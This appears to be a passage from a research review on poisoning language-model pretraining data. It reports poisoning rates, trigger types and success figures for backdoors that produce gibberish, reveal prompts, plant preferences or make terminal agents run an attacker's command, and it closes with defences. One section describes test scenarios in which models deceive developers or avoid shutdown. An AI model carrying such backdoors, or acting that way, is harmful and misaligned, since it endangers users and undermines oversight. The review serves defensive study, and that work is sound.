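Anthropic adds that attackers gain little from knowing the exact number, because their main difficulty is getting text into a training corpus at all. For example, an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned page could make that page longer. This argument is reasonable, but it also makes the number 250 less important than the headlines made it seem.

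The claim that defenders have the advantage depends on how well they can search the training data. If the clean documents in the 13B model's corpus were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer picking documents at random would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one. Automatic filters could find gibberish far more easily, but they might miss poisoned documents that read like ordinary prose.

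Withholding the code also makes the result harder to check. Repeating the main experiment means rebuilding it from the paper's description and paying to pretrain models of up to 13 billion parameters. The language-switching experiments would be much cheaper to repeat, because the Pythia models are public and need only a little extra training.

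## Simple behaviours and opinions planted in pretraining, after clean post-training

The gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted worked at the end of pretraining, but companies don't normally release a model at that stage. Web text enters during pretraining, and every later stage of training can overwrite what the model learned from it. Builders of model organisms mostly avoid this problem by planting the flaw late, as Sleeper Agents did. Few teams have tested how much survives, because each test requires pretraining a poisoned model and then turning it into an assistant.

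### Four behaviours at a poisoning rate of 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues released the first large test in October 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR 2025. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and placed the poison at random positions in the data. They tried to teach each poisoned model one of four behaviours. They then gave every model the same clean post-training, with SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

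| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | What the researchers measured | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100, according to another model | Up to 100% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt revealed in the best of ten answers | More than a handwritten attack got from a clean model, except at 604M |
| Preferring one product, or one wrong answer, to the alternative | No | How often the model gave the planted answer the higher probability | Consistently more often than a clean model |
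| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe | No measurable increase |

The gibberish backdoor was also precise, since the poisoned models answered as fluently as clean models when the trigger was absent. The second behaviour, revealing the prompt, could let an attacker steal confidential instructions from a company's chatbot. People can already talk many clean models into revealing their prompts, but the backdoor worked better, and its lead grew when the attacker could try several times. Prompt extraction was the only behaviour that clearly worked better in larger models.

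To plant opinions, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual comparisons, the planted answer was always wrong. Each pair had 50 questions, 40 for training and ten for testing. The poisoned models favoured the planted answer on the test questions, which they had not seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the lowest workable rate only with gibberish, their strongest attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues fall between these amounts. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the rate and the number of poisoned tokens changed together, and the experiment can't show which one determines survival.

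Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus they used, and if an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, up to 0.27% of the corpus would be poisoned. The argument is weaker for Dolma 3, a newer corpus, where Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. That would still exceed the threshold for producing gibberish, but it is far below the rate at which Zhang's team tested the other three behaviours.

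Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the gibberish and prompt-repetition attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained on 210 billion tokens. The model learned both behaviours with about 0.1% of the data poisoned. They used roughly ten times as much training text per parameter as Zhang and colleagues did for their 7B model, so the attacks do not work only on undertrained models. The experiment does not show that the behaviours survive post-training.

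### The triggered removal of refusals

The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when the trigger appears, is closest to the unsafe conduct that safety researchers build into model organisms. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten this backdoor, unlike the backdoors in Sleeper Agents.

In the ICLR version, Zhang and colleagues replace this explanation. They write that the models never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor for post-training to remove. The trigger did change the output, but mostly into incoherent text. The evidence for the new explanation is fairly thin, because the team had only sample outputs from the models before safety training and no measured success rate. If the new explanation is right, the experiment doesn't show whether a refusal backdoor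 that was learned in pretraining would survive post-training.

Producing gibberish or repetition takes almost no ability, but complying with a harmful request requires writing a coherent answer to a new question. The models were poorly equipped for this because they had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. The 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained model of the same size and 56% for a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues consider their models reasonable approximations of finished ones. That seems fair for gibberish, but the models' lower ability could fully explain why the attack failed to make them comply with harmful requests.

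Models that can already answer questions learn this backdoor easily. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during SFT in Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the training data (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may need a higher poisoning rate in pretraining, and that pretraining data alone may be a difficult way to plant it in practice. They also think a more capable model might learn it, given enough poisoned data, but testing these ideas requires models that write coherently.

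### A planted preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues studied opinions more closely in July 2026, partly because most planted opinions survive automatic rewriting of web pages. They used three pairs of competing companies, one pair each for cars, aircraft and vaccines, and trained each poisoned model to favour one company in one pair.

They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples, without any preference training.

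To measure the preference, the researchers gave the model a question it had not trained on and two possible completions, identical except that the companies' names had changed places. They compared the log-likelihood of the two completions:

log-likelihood = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gives each token in turn. The model is more likely to write the completion with the higher total. The score is the share of questions on which that completion favours the attacker's company. If a clean model favours the company on 10 of 20 questions and a poisoned model on 14, their scores are 50% and 70%, and the shift is 20 percentage points.

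The table gives the average shift over the three pairs of companies, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before SFT | 0.1% poison, after SFT | 0.001% poison, before SFT | 0.001% poison, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
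| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the highest poisoning rate, pretraining shifted the preference by 19 to 21 points in models of every size. SFT then removed more than half of the shift in the smallest model and over 85% of it in the two largest. In the 1.3B model, using 100 times as much poison barely changed the shift that remained after SFT. The smallest shifts are probably within the noise, because in the 709M model the lowest poisoning rate left a larger shift than the highest.

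Before SFT, a tenfold difference in poisoning rate mattered little when the models saw similar amounts of poison. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65M model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709M model saw about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. With about ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively. This is similar to what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, even though opinions have to compete with other text about the companies.

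Part of the drop after SFT may come from a change in the test format. Graf and colleagues questioned the pretrained models in the same layout as the planted text, but questioned the fine-tuned models in a chat layout. Some of the preference might therefore still be in the weights without showing up in a conversation. For an attacker who wants to influence a chatbot's users, the lower figure, measured after SFT, is the relevant one. Graf and colleagues also tried two other layouts for the planted text. At 1.3 billion parameters, one left a shift of 2.2 points after SFT and the other left none.

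Another weakness of this measure, shared by Zhang and colleagues' test of opinions, is that it records only which completion is more probable, not by how much. A model could switch from slightly favouring one company to slightly favouring the other while its written answers hardly changed. Neither experiment shows how often a user would read a biased recommendation.

### Which behaviours last

Together, the two studies suggest that a simple reaction to a rare trigger outlasts a general opinion. A plausible reason is that clean post-training data, like clean web text, never contain the trigger, whereas the model expresses an opinion when it answers ordinary questions, and post-training changes those answers. This would explain why general clean text weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor far less than training on the opposite behaviour did. No experiment has tested the explanation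 directly by giving a backdoor and an opinion the same amount of poison and the same post-training.

If it is right, web attackers must choose between poison that survives post-training best but is removed when developers rewrite the corpus, and poison that survives rewriting but is weakened by post-training. Not every developer rewrites web text, though, and a company with a commercial motive might be satisfied with a very small bias spread over millions of conversations.

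Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted preference. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size for opinions, and still measured an effect at 7 billion parameters, after DPO as well as SFT. Differences in training could explain the conflicting results. Graf and colleagues used the same SFT recipe for every model, and larger models may learn more from it. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had seen only about 14 tokens per parameter and went through different post-training. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will lose more of a planted opinion.

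### Planted accounts of how AI systems behave

Both sets of models had much less post-training than a commercial assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used longer post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and mixed in about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in another's. The researchers then trained the models with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

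The researchers tested the models with short scenarios that offered one acceptable action and one harmful one, such as deceiving the developer or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, a model with no added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about good conduct cut this to 9%, while documents about bad conduct raised it only to 51%. On topics the documents did not cover, those about bad conduct had no effect.

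After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had read about good conduct still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The model that had read bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one without added documents, perhaps because seeing bad behaviour early makes it easier for later training to target. However, Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding the text did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

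This experiment models a developer choosing its own data, and an outsider could hardly supply 1% of a corpus. But it shows that a broad disposition learned in pretraining can survive realistic SFT and DPO when they don't work against it. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power, so they did little to reinforce or replace the good conduct. Developers would be more likely to train against misconduct planted by an attacker.

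Timing also helps the developer. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that artificial marks in their training data were easier to detect in the model if it had seen them late in training. A web author can't choose when a document appears in training. Developers often use more carefully selected text towards the end of pretraining, which may leave less room for planted pages when they would have the most effect.

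### Biases that nobody planted

Researchers disagree about which training stage gives ordinary models their biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on one another's instruction data and found that their cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, depended mostly on the pretrained model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, and finds that the language of the prompt can amplify it.

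The two results can both be true, since developers may teach attitudes to world politics in post-training without correcting errors of judgement. A planted political opinion would then compete with those taught in post-training, though it might still survive in another language. After ordinary post-training in English, Waight and colleagues' model still gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese.

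### Harmless poison in full-scale models

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers test persistence at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own large models and checking for them at the end of training. Two open projects, Gaperon and Apertus, have since planted such backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied how the Gaperon models process a trigger, a separate question from whether post-training removes the backdoor.

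*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a test designed to measure how well poisoning persists through realistic post-training. The developers planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each, alongside the conversations meant to make the model answer in German. The corpus had more than 13 trillion tokens and included correct facts that competed with the false ones. The developers deliberately used very little poison, to limit side effects and to test amounts that nobody had studied before.

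Their account of the design gives no results. Antoun and colleagues later found that the released models did not respond reliably to the German trigger, but that alone doesn't show whether the models never learned the backdoor or lost it in post-training. Telling which happened would require running the same test on copies saved before and after post-training.

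## Commands planted in pretraining for agents that use a terminal

Backdoors that produce gibberish or planted opinions affect only what a model writes, but a backdoored agent with access to a terminal can also run commands that start programs and change files. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors in agents through fine-tuning data, stored memory or other parts that developers add after pretraining. In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned pretraining data alone can plant a backdoor in an agent.

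This is the clearest case so far of a model-organism technique that still works for an attacker who controls only training data. The attacker in the study can add text making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, but does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or how the developer will turn the model into an agent. Poison modelled on synthetic document fine-tuning lasted longer than poison modelled on conversations, and all the results below come from the first kind.

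*Malice in Agentland* (2025), which examines the same supply-chain threats as ServiceNow's article, describes one earlier attack that comes close to this level of access. The attacker tampers with the environment where a developer records an agent's work for use as training data, and needs no direct access to the training pipeline. But the tampered recordings enter after pretraining, so fewer later training stages can overwrite what the model learns from them.

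### Training and testing the agents

The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. All later training was clean. They first used SFT on about 150,000 examples, mostly an even mix of terminal tasks and general requests, with some safety examples. They then used DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could score. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

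The researchers tested two triggers. The target's own users include the first in their ordinary requests, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. The attacker must supply the second later, for instance on a web page that the agent reads.

For each trigger, the researchers gave the agents about 1,000 requests that were not in the training data, collected 32 answers to each, and searched the answers for the attacker's command. They had another model judge a sample of the commands rather than running them. It rated 98.5% of those produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the supplied one as ready to run.

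The table gives averages over the three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Supplied trigger, any of 32 attempts | Supplied trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% |
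| 4B | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% |

The trigger that arises in ordinary use was far more effective, and it worked just as well in forms that never appeared in the poisoned data. But success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7B models, which differed only in their random seeds. Because the developer does a single training run, the attacker's success depends partly on chance.

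Without a trigger, the finished agents never wrote the command on a standard set of terminal tasks. On the test requests with the supplied trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never wrote it. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

### What 92.7% means

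The 92.7% figure counts a request as a success if the command appears in any of the 32 answers. On a single attempt, the 4B agents wrote the command 50.9% of the time. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That figure is a reasonable measure of the danger to a large group of users, but readers could easily mistake it for the risk in one session. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), explicitly warns against that reading and notes that the experiment does not show that commercial agents have such backdoors.

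The two measures also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the supplied trigger at 4B, *p* is 1.8%, so 32 independent attempts would produce the command at least once about 44% of the time. Only 10.5% of requests actually produced it in 32 attempts, because the successes were concentrated in certain requests and training runs. The requests that did produce the command had it in about 17% of their answers (1.8 ÷ 10.5).

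Repeating one request 32 times is therefore a poor stand-in for 32 people making different requests. Against a model where the attack succeeds 1.8% of the time on average, an attacker who reached 32 people with unrelated requests would have a chance of at least one success much closer to 44% than to 10.5%. The same measurements can understate the risk to a large organisation, though they can also overstate the risk to one user.

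### The backdoor became visible during clean training

Later training weakened the planted behaviour in most of the earlier persistence experiments, but here SFT, the first stage of clean post-training, made it more frequent. Straight after pretraining, the three 4B models responded to the ordinary trigger in 1.3% to 85.0% of requests, with an average of 30.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute the generally low rates at this stage to the models not having learned the layout of the agent's conversations. SFT taught them that layout, and the average rose to 92.0%.

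It hardly changed over the next two stages, at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the supplied trigger, the average rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after SFT and 13.8% after DPO, then fell to 10.5% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the pretrained model in the agent's format might conclude that it was safe, then discover the backdoor only after SFT, if at all.

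The developer in this scenario does not know about the attacker's command, so none of the later training taught the agents to avoid it. The safety data came from conversations about harmful requests, whereas the test requests were ordinary terminal work. This is realistic for an unsuspecting developer, but the post-training was small compared with, for example, that of Tice and colleagues, who used nearly 30 times as many preference pairs (270,000). A commercial developer's longer training might remove more of the backdoor, but the attack's success rate stayed nearly constant through DPO and reinforcement learning, so there is little evidence that it would.

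Clean training has also done poorly against backdoors planted in agents by other means. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that the team behind BadAgent, an earlier attack, had limited success removing its backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data.

### How much poison the attack needed

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, averaging 200 tokens each. To test whether less poisoned data would work, the researchers trained more models, but only once per setting because of the cost. The table shows results for the supplied trigger, where at least one success in 32 attempts counts as a success. The smaller models in these runs used smaller corpora, with 15 billion tokens for the 0.6B model and 40 billion for the 1.7B model.

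| Poisoned documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 20.0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4B model still wrote the command at least once over repeated attempts for about 14 of the 1,000 requests. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably caused it. The rate on a single attempt was 0.07%. Using 20 times as many documents gave a slightly lower result, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between single runs.

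The paper's abstract can make these results look stronger than they are. It reports a success rate of about 92% at 4B, which is an average for the ordinary trigger. It also reports that the success rate stays above zero when the poisoning rate falls to 0.0005%, but that result comes from one run with the supplied trigger, where the success rate was already much lower.

Nobody knows how many poisoned documents the stronger attack needs. With the ordinary trigger, 2,500 documents had no effect on the finished 0.6B and 1.7B agents, and 250 had no effect on the 4B agent. The experiments did not include any amount between 250 and 500,000 documents for a 4B model with this trigger, so the minimum could lie anywhere in that range.

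The failure with 250 documents also contrasts less with the gibberish backdoors than it seems to, because those documents held only about 50,000 tokens in total, compared with 420,000 in the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The run with 2,500 documents is a closer match in tokens, and it produced a barely detectable backdoor. Getting a finished agent to write a particular command therefore still looks much harder than getting a pretrained model to write nonsense.

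An outsider would struggle to supply 500,000 poisoned documents. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of comments posted on web pages made it through text extraction and filtering, so the attacker would have to post about 12.5 million comments. The poisoned documents were also several times longer than the comments in that test. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 50 million poisoned documents. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 might be enough for a corpus of any size. The runs with less poison are too few and too inconsistent to show which is right.

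### Why success rose with model size here and fell elsewhere

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, larger models were easier to backdoor. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that after SFT, larger models kept less of a planted preference between companies. The two experiments differ in almost every factor that could explain the conflict.

| | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Graf and colleagues |
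|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A fixed command after a trigger | A preference for one company, with no trigger |
| Measure | Requests for which at least one of 32 answers contains the command | Questions on which the model gives the planted preference a higher probability |
| Model sizes | 0.6B to 4B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
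| Poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.1% | About 100 million at every size | About 2.6 million to 52 million |
| Later training | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | SFT |
| Result in larger models | Success rises from 13.1% to 92.7% | Remaining shift falls from 7.4 to 2.6 percentage points |

No study has isolated the cause, but the difference in behaviour is a plausible one. If larger models learn more from every example, clean post-training should change their opinions more, but it would not directly weaken a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the post-training data.

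This is hard to check with the available measures. Graf and colleagues could compare each model's preference before and after SFT. For the agents, the figures from before SFT are unreliable because the models could not yet use the format, so nobody can calculate how much of the backdoor each model kept. Most of the difference between sizes was already present after SFT, when the success rates for the ordinary trigger were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, but perhaps those models learned it better in pretraining.

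The model sizes barely overlap either. In the preference experiment, most of the fall occurred between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while the smallest agent had 600 million. The effect of size could even reverse somewhere in between.

Both experiments varied more than model size. The agents all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. In the preference experiment, tokens per parameter stayed constant, but larger models trained on more poisoned text. These differences could matter because Halder and colleagues, who did not study backdoors, found that the damage they measured also varied with the length of training.

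Earlier evidence is also mixed, and Zhang and colleagues called the effect of size an open question. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two fine-tuning attacks that larger models seemed more susceptible to, in one case perhaps because they follow instructions better. Bowen and colleagues found the same general trend. But fine-tuning poisons a model that can already answer questions, so these studies provide little evidence about what survives from pretraining.

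A direct test would plant both behaviours in the same series of models, with equal amounts of poison and identical post-training. It would also need a way to measure the backdoor before SFT.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model, because success had not levelled off at the sizes they trained. Three sizes spanning a sevenfold range are a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger. Their extra runs also depart from the trend of success rising with size. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 20.8% for the 1.7B agent and 0.8% for the 4B agent. The 1.7B rate was also higher than that of all three 1.7B agents in the main experiment, which had seen about ten times as many poisoned documents. The corpora differed in size and each result comes from one run, so this does not show that the trend is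 false, but the paper's statement that success rises with size in every configuration is too strong.

### Limits of the experiment

The planted behaviour was a fixed piece of text. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining data could teach an agent to tailor a harmful command to the computer it is working on, or to respond to a trigger it can recognise only by combining several pieces of information. They are particularly concerned about a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. The Sleeper Agents models did something similar, but only after fine-tuning. No experiment has yet produced such behaviour in a finished agent by poisoning only its pretraining data.

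The agents were also weak. On the standard terminal test, the 4B agents started with the right command on 67.2% of tasks and matched the whole reference answer on 11.5%, though some answers that differed from the reference may also have been correct. The reinforcement learning tasks required only one response each, and the backdoor tests examined single answers. In real work, an agent may take dozens of steps and see the result of each one. The experiment does not show whether the extra steps would give the backdoor more chances to activate or the agent more chances to notice something wrong.

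The training also left out midtraining, a stage that many developers now use between pretraining and post-training to give extra weight to high-quality text. Midtraining might weaken the backdoor, since it adds more clean training after most of the web text, or it could strengthen the backdoor if some of the poison passed as high-quality text. The researchers leave this question open.

Finally, they assumed the poison was already in the corpus. They added the poisoned documents to FineWeb after its developers had filtered the web pages, so these documents never went through the filters. They also did not test automatic rewriting, which could change or drop the exact command that an attack depends on and so defeat it.

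The researchers released their code, whereas Souly and colleagues withheld theirs. Other groups can therefore repeat the experiment more easily, which is especially useful because results varied widely between runs. Pretraining the 4B model took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, which a well-funded university group could manage. An attacker could also use the code to rehearse on a substitute model, but would still have to get half a million documents into someone else's corpus.

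### Defences in the data and at the point of action

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to where pretraining text comes from. Developers could prefer trusted sources, give anonymous web text less weight and screen documents for signs of poisoning. The researchers warn that the poison is hard to spot because it reads like ordinary text, and that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it.

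Their own results suggest that a less thorough filter might still help. In the 4B runs with the supplied trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents by 90%, as a filter that misses one in ten would, reduced success from 20.0% to 0.8%. But a 1.7B model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, which is a reason not to rely on this.

They consider it more practical to check what the agent does. The attack does no harm until a command runs, so checking each command before it runs doesn't require finding the trigger or the poisoned documents. It can also stop harmful commands with other causes, such as a mistake or a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

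These checks can take several forms:

- Least privilege gives the agent only the access that its current task requires. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent should lose that access when the task ends.
- A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, limits the damage if a harmful command does run.
- A list of permitted commands blocks everything else, or a separate classifier screens each command before it runs.
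- A person confirms actions that could do serious harm or would be difficult to undo.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* gives similar advice to companies whose coding agents read unfamiliar files. It also recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, restricting its network connections and recording its actions. The last of these helps mainly with finding out what happened afterwards.

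Each defence has drawbacks. An agent with few permissions can do less useful work, and a person who has to approve hundreds of routine commands may stop reading them. A classifier can miss a command that looks normal. The survey of agent threats concludes that no single defence is sufficient and that developers should combine several independent ones. Hu and colleagues did not test any of these defences against their backdoor, so there are no figures for how often each would have stopped it.

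Methods that look for a backdoor in the agent itself are less developed. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested whether token probabilities could reliably separate normal runs from backdoored ones, and concluded that defences built for standalone models do not carry over directly to agents. An agent plans, reads documents and uses tools over many steps, which can hide the signs of a backdoor among harmless text. ReAgent, another method that *LLM agents security duality* describes, looks for actions that do not fit the agent's written reasoning. That may work if the command appears without explanation, but an agent that had learned a false reason for running the command might give it and seem consistent.

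Checks on commands suit the attack in this experiment because the harmful command is separate from the work the user asked for. They would be much less effective against a coding agent that hides a flaw in a program it was asked to write. Any sensible permission system would let the agent save the file, so someone would have to find the flaw by reviewing or testing the code.
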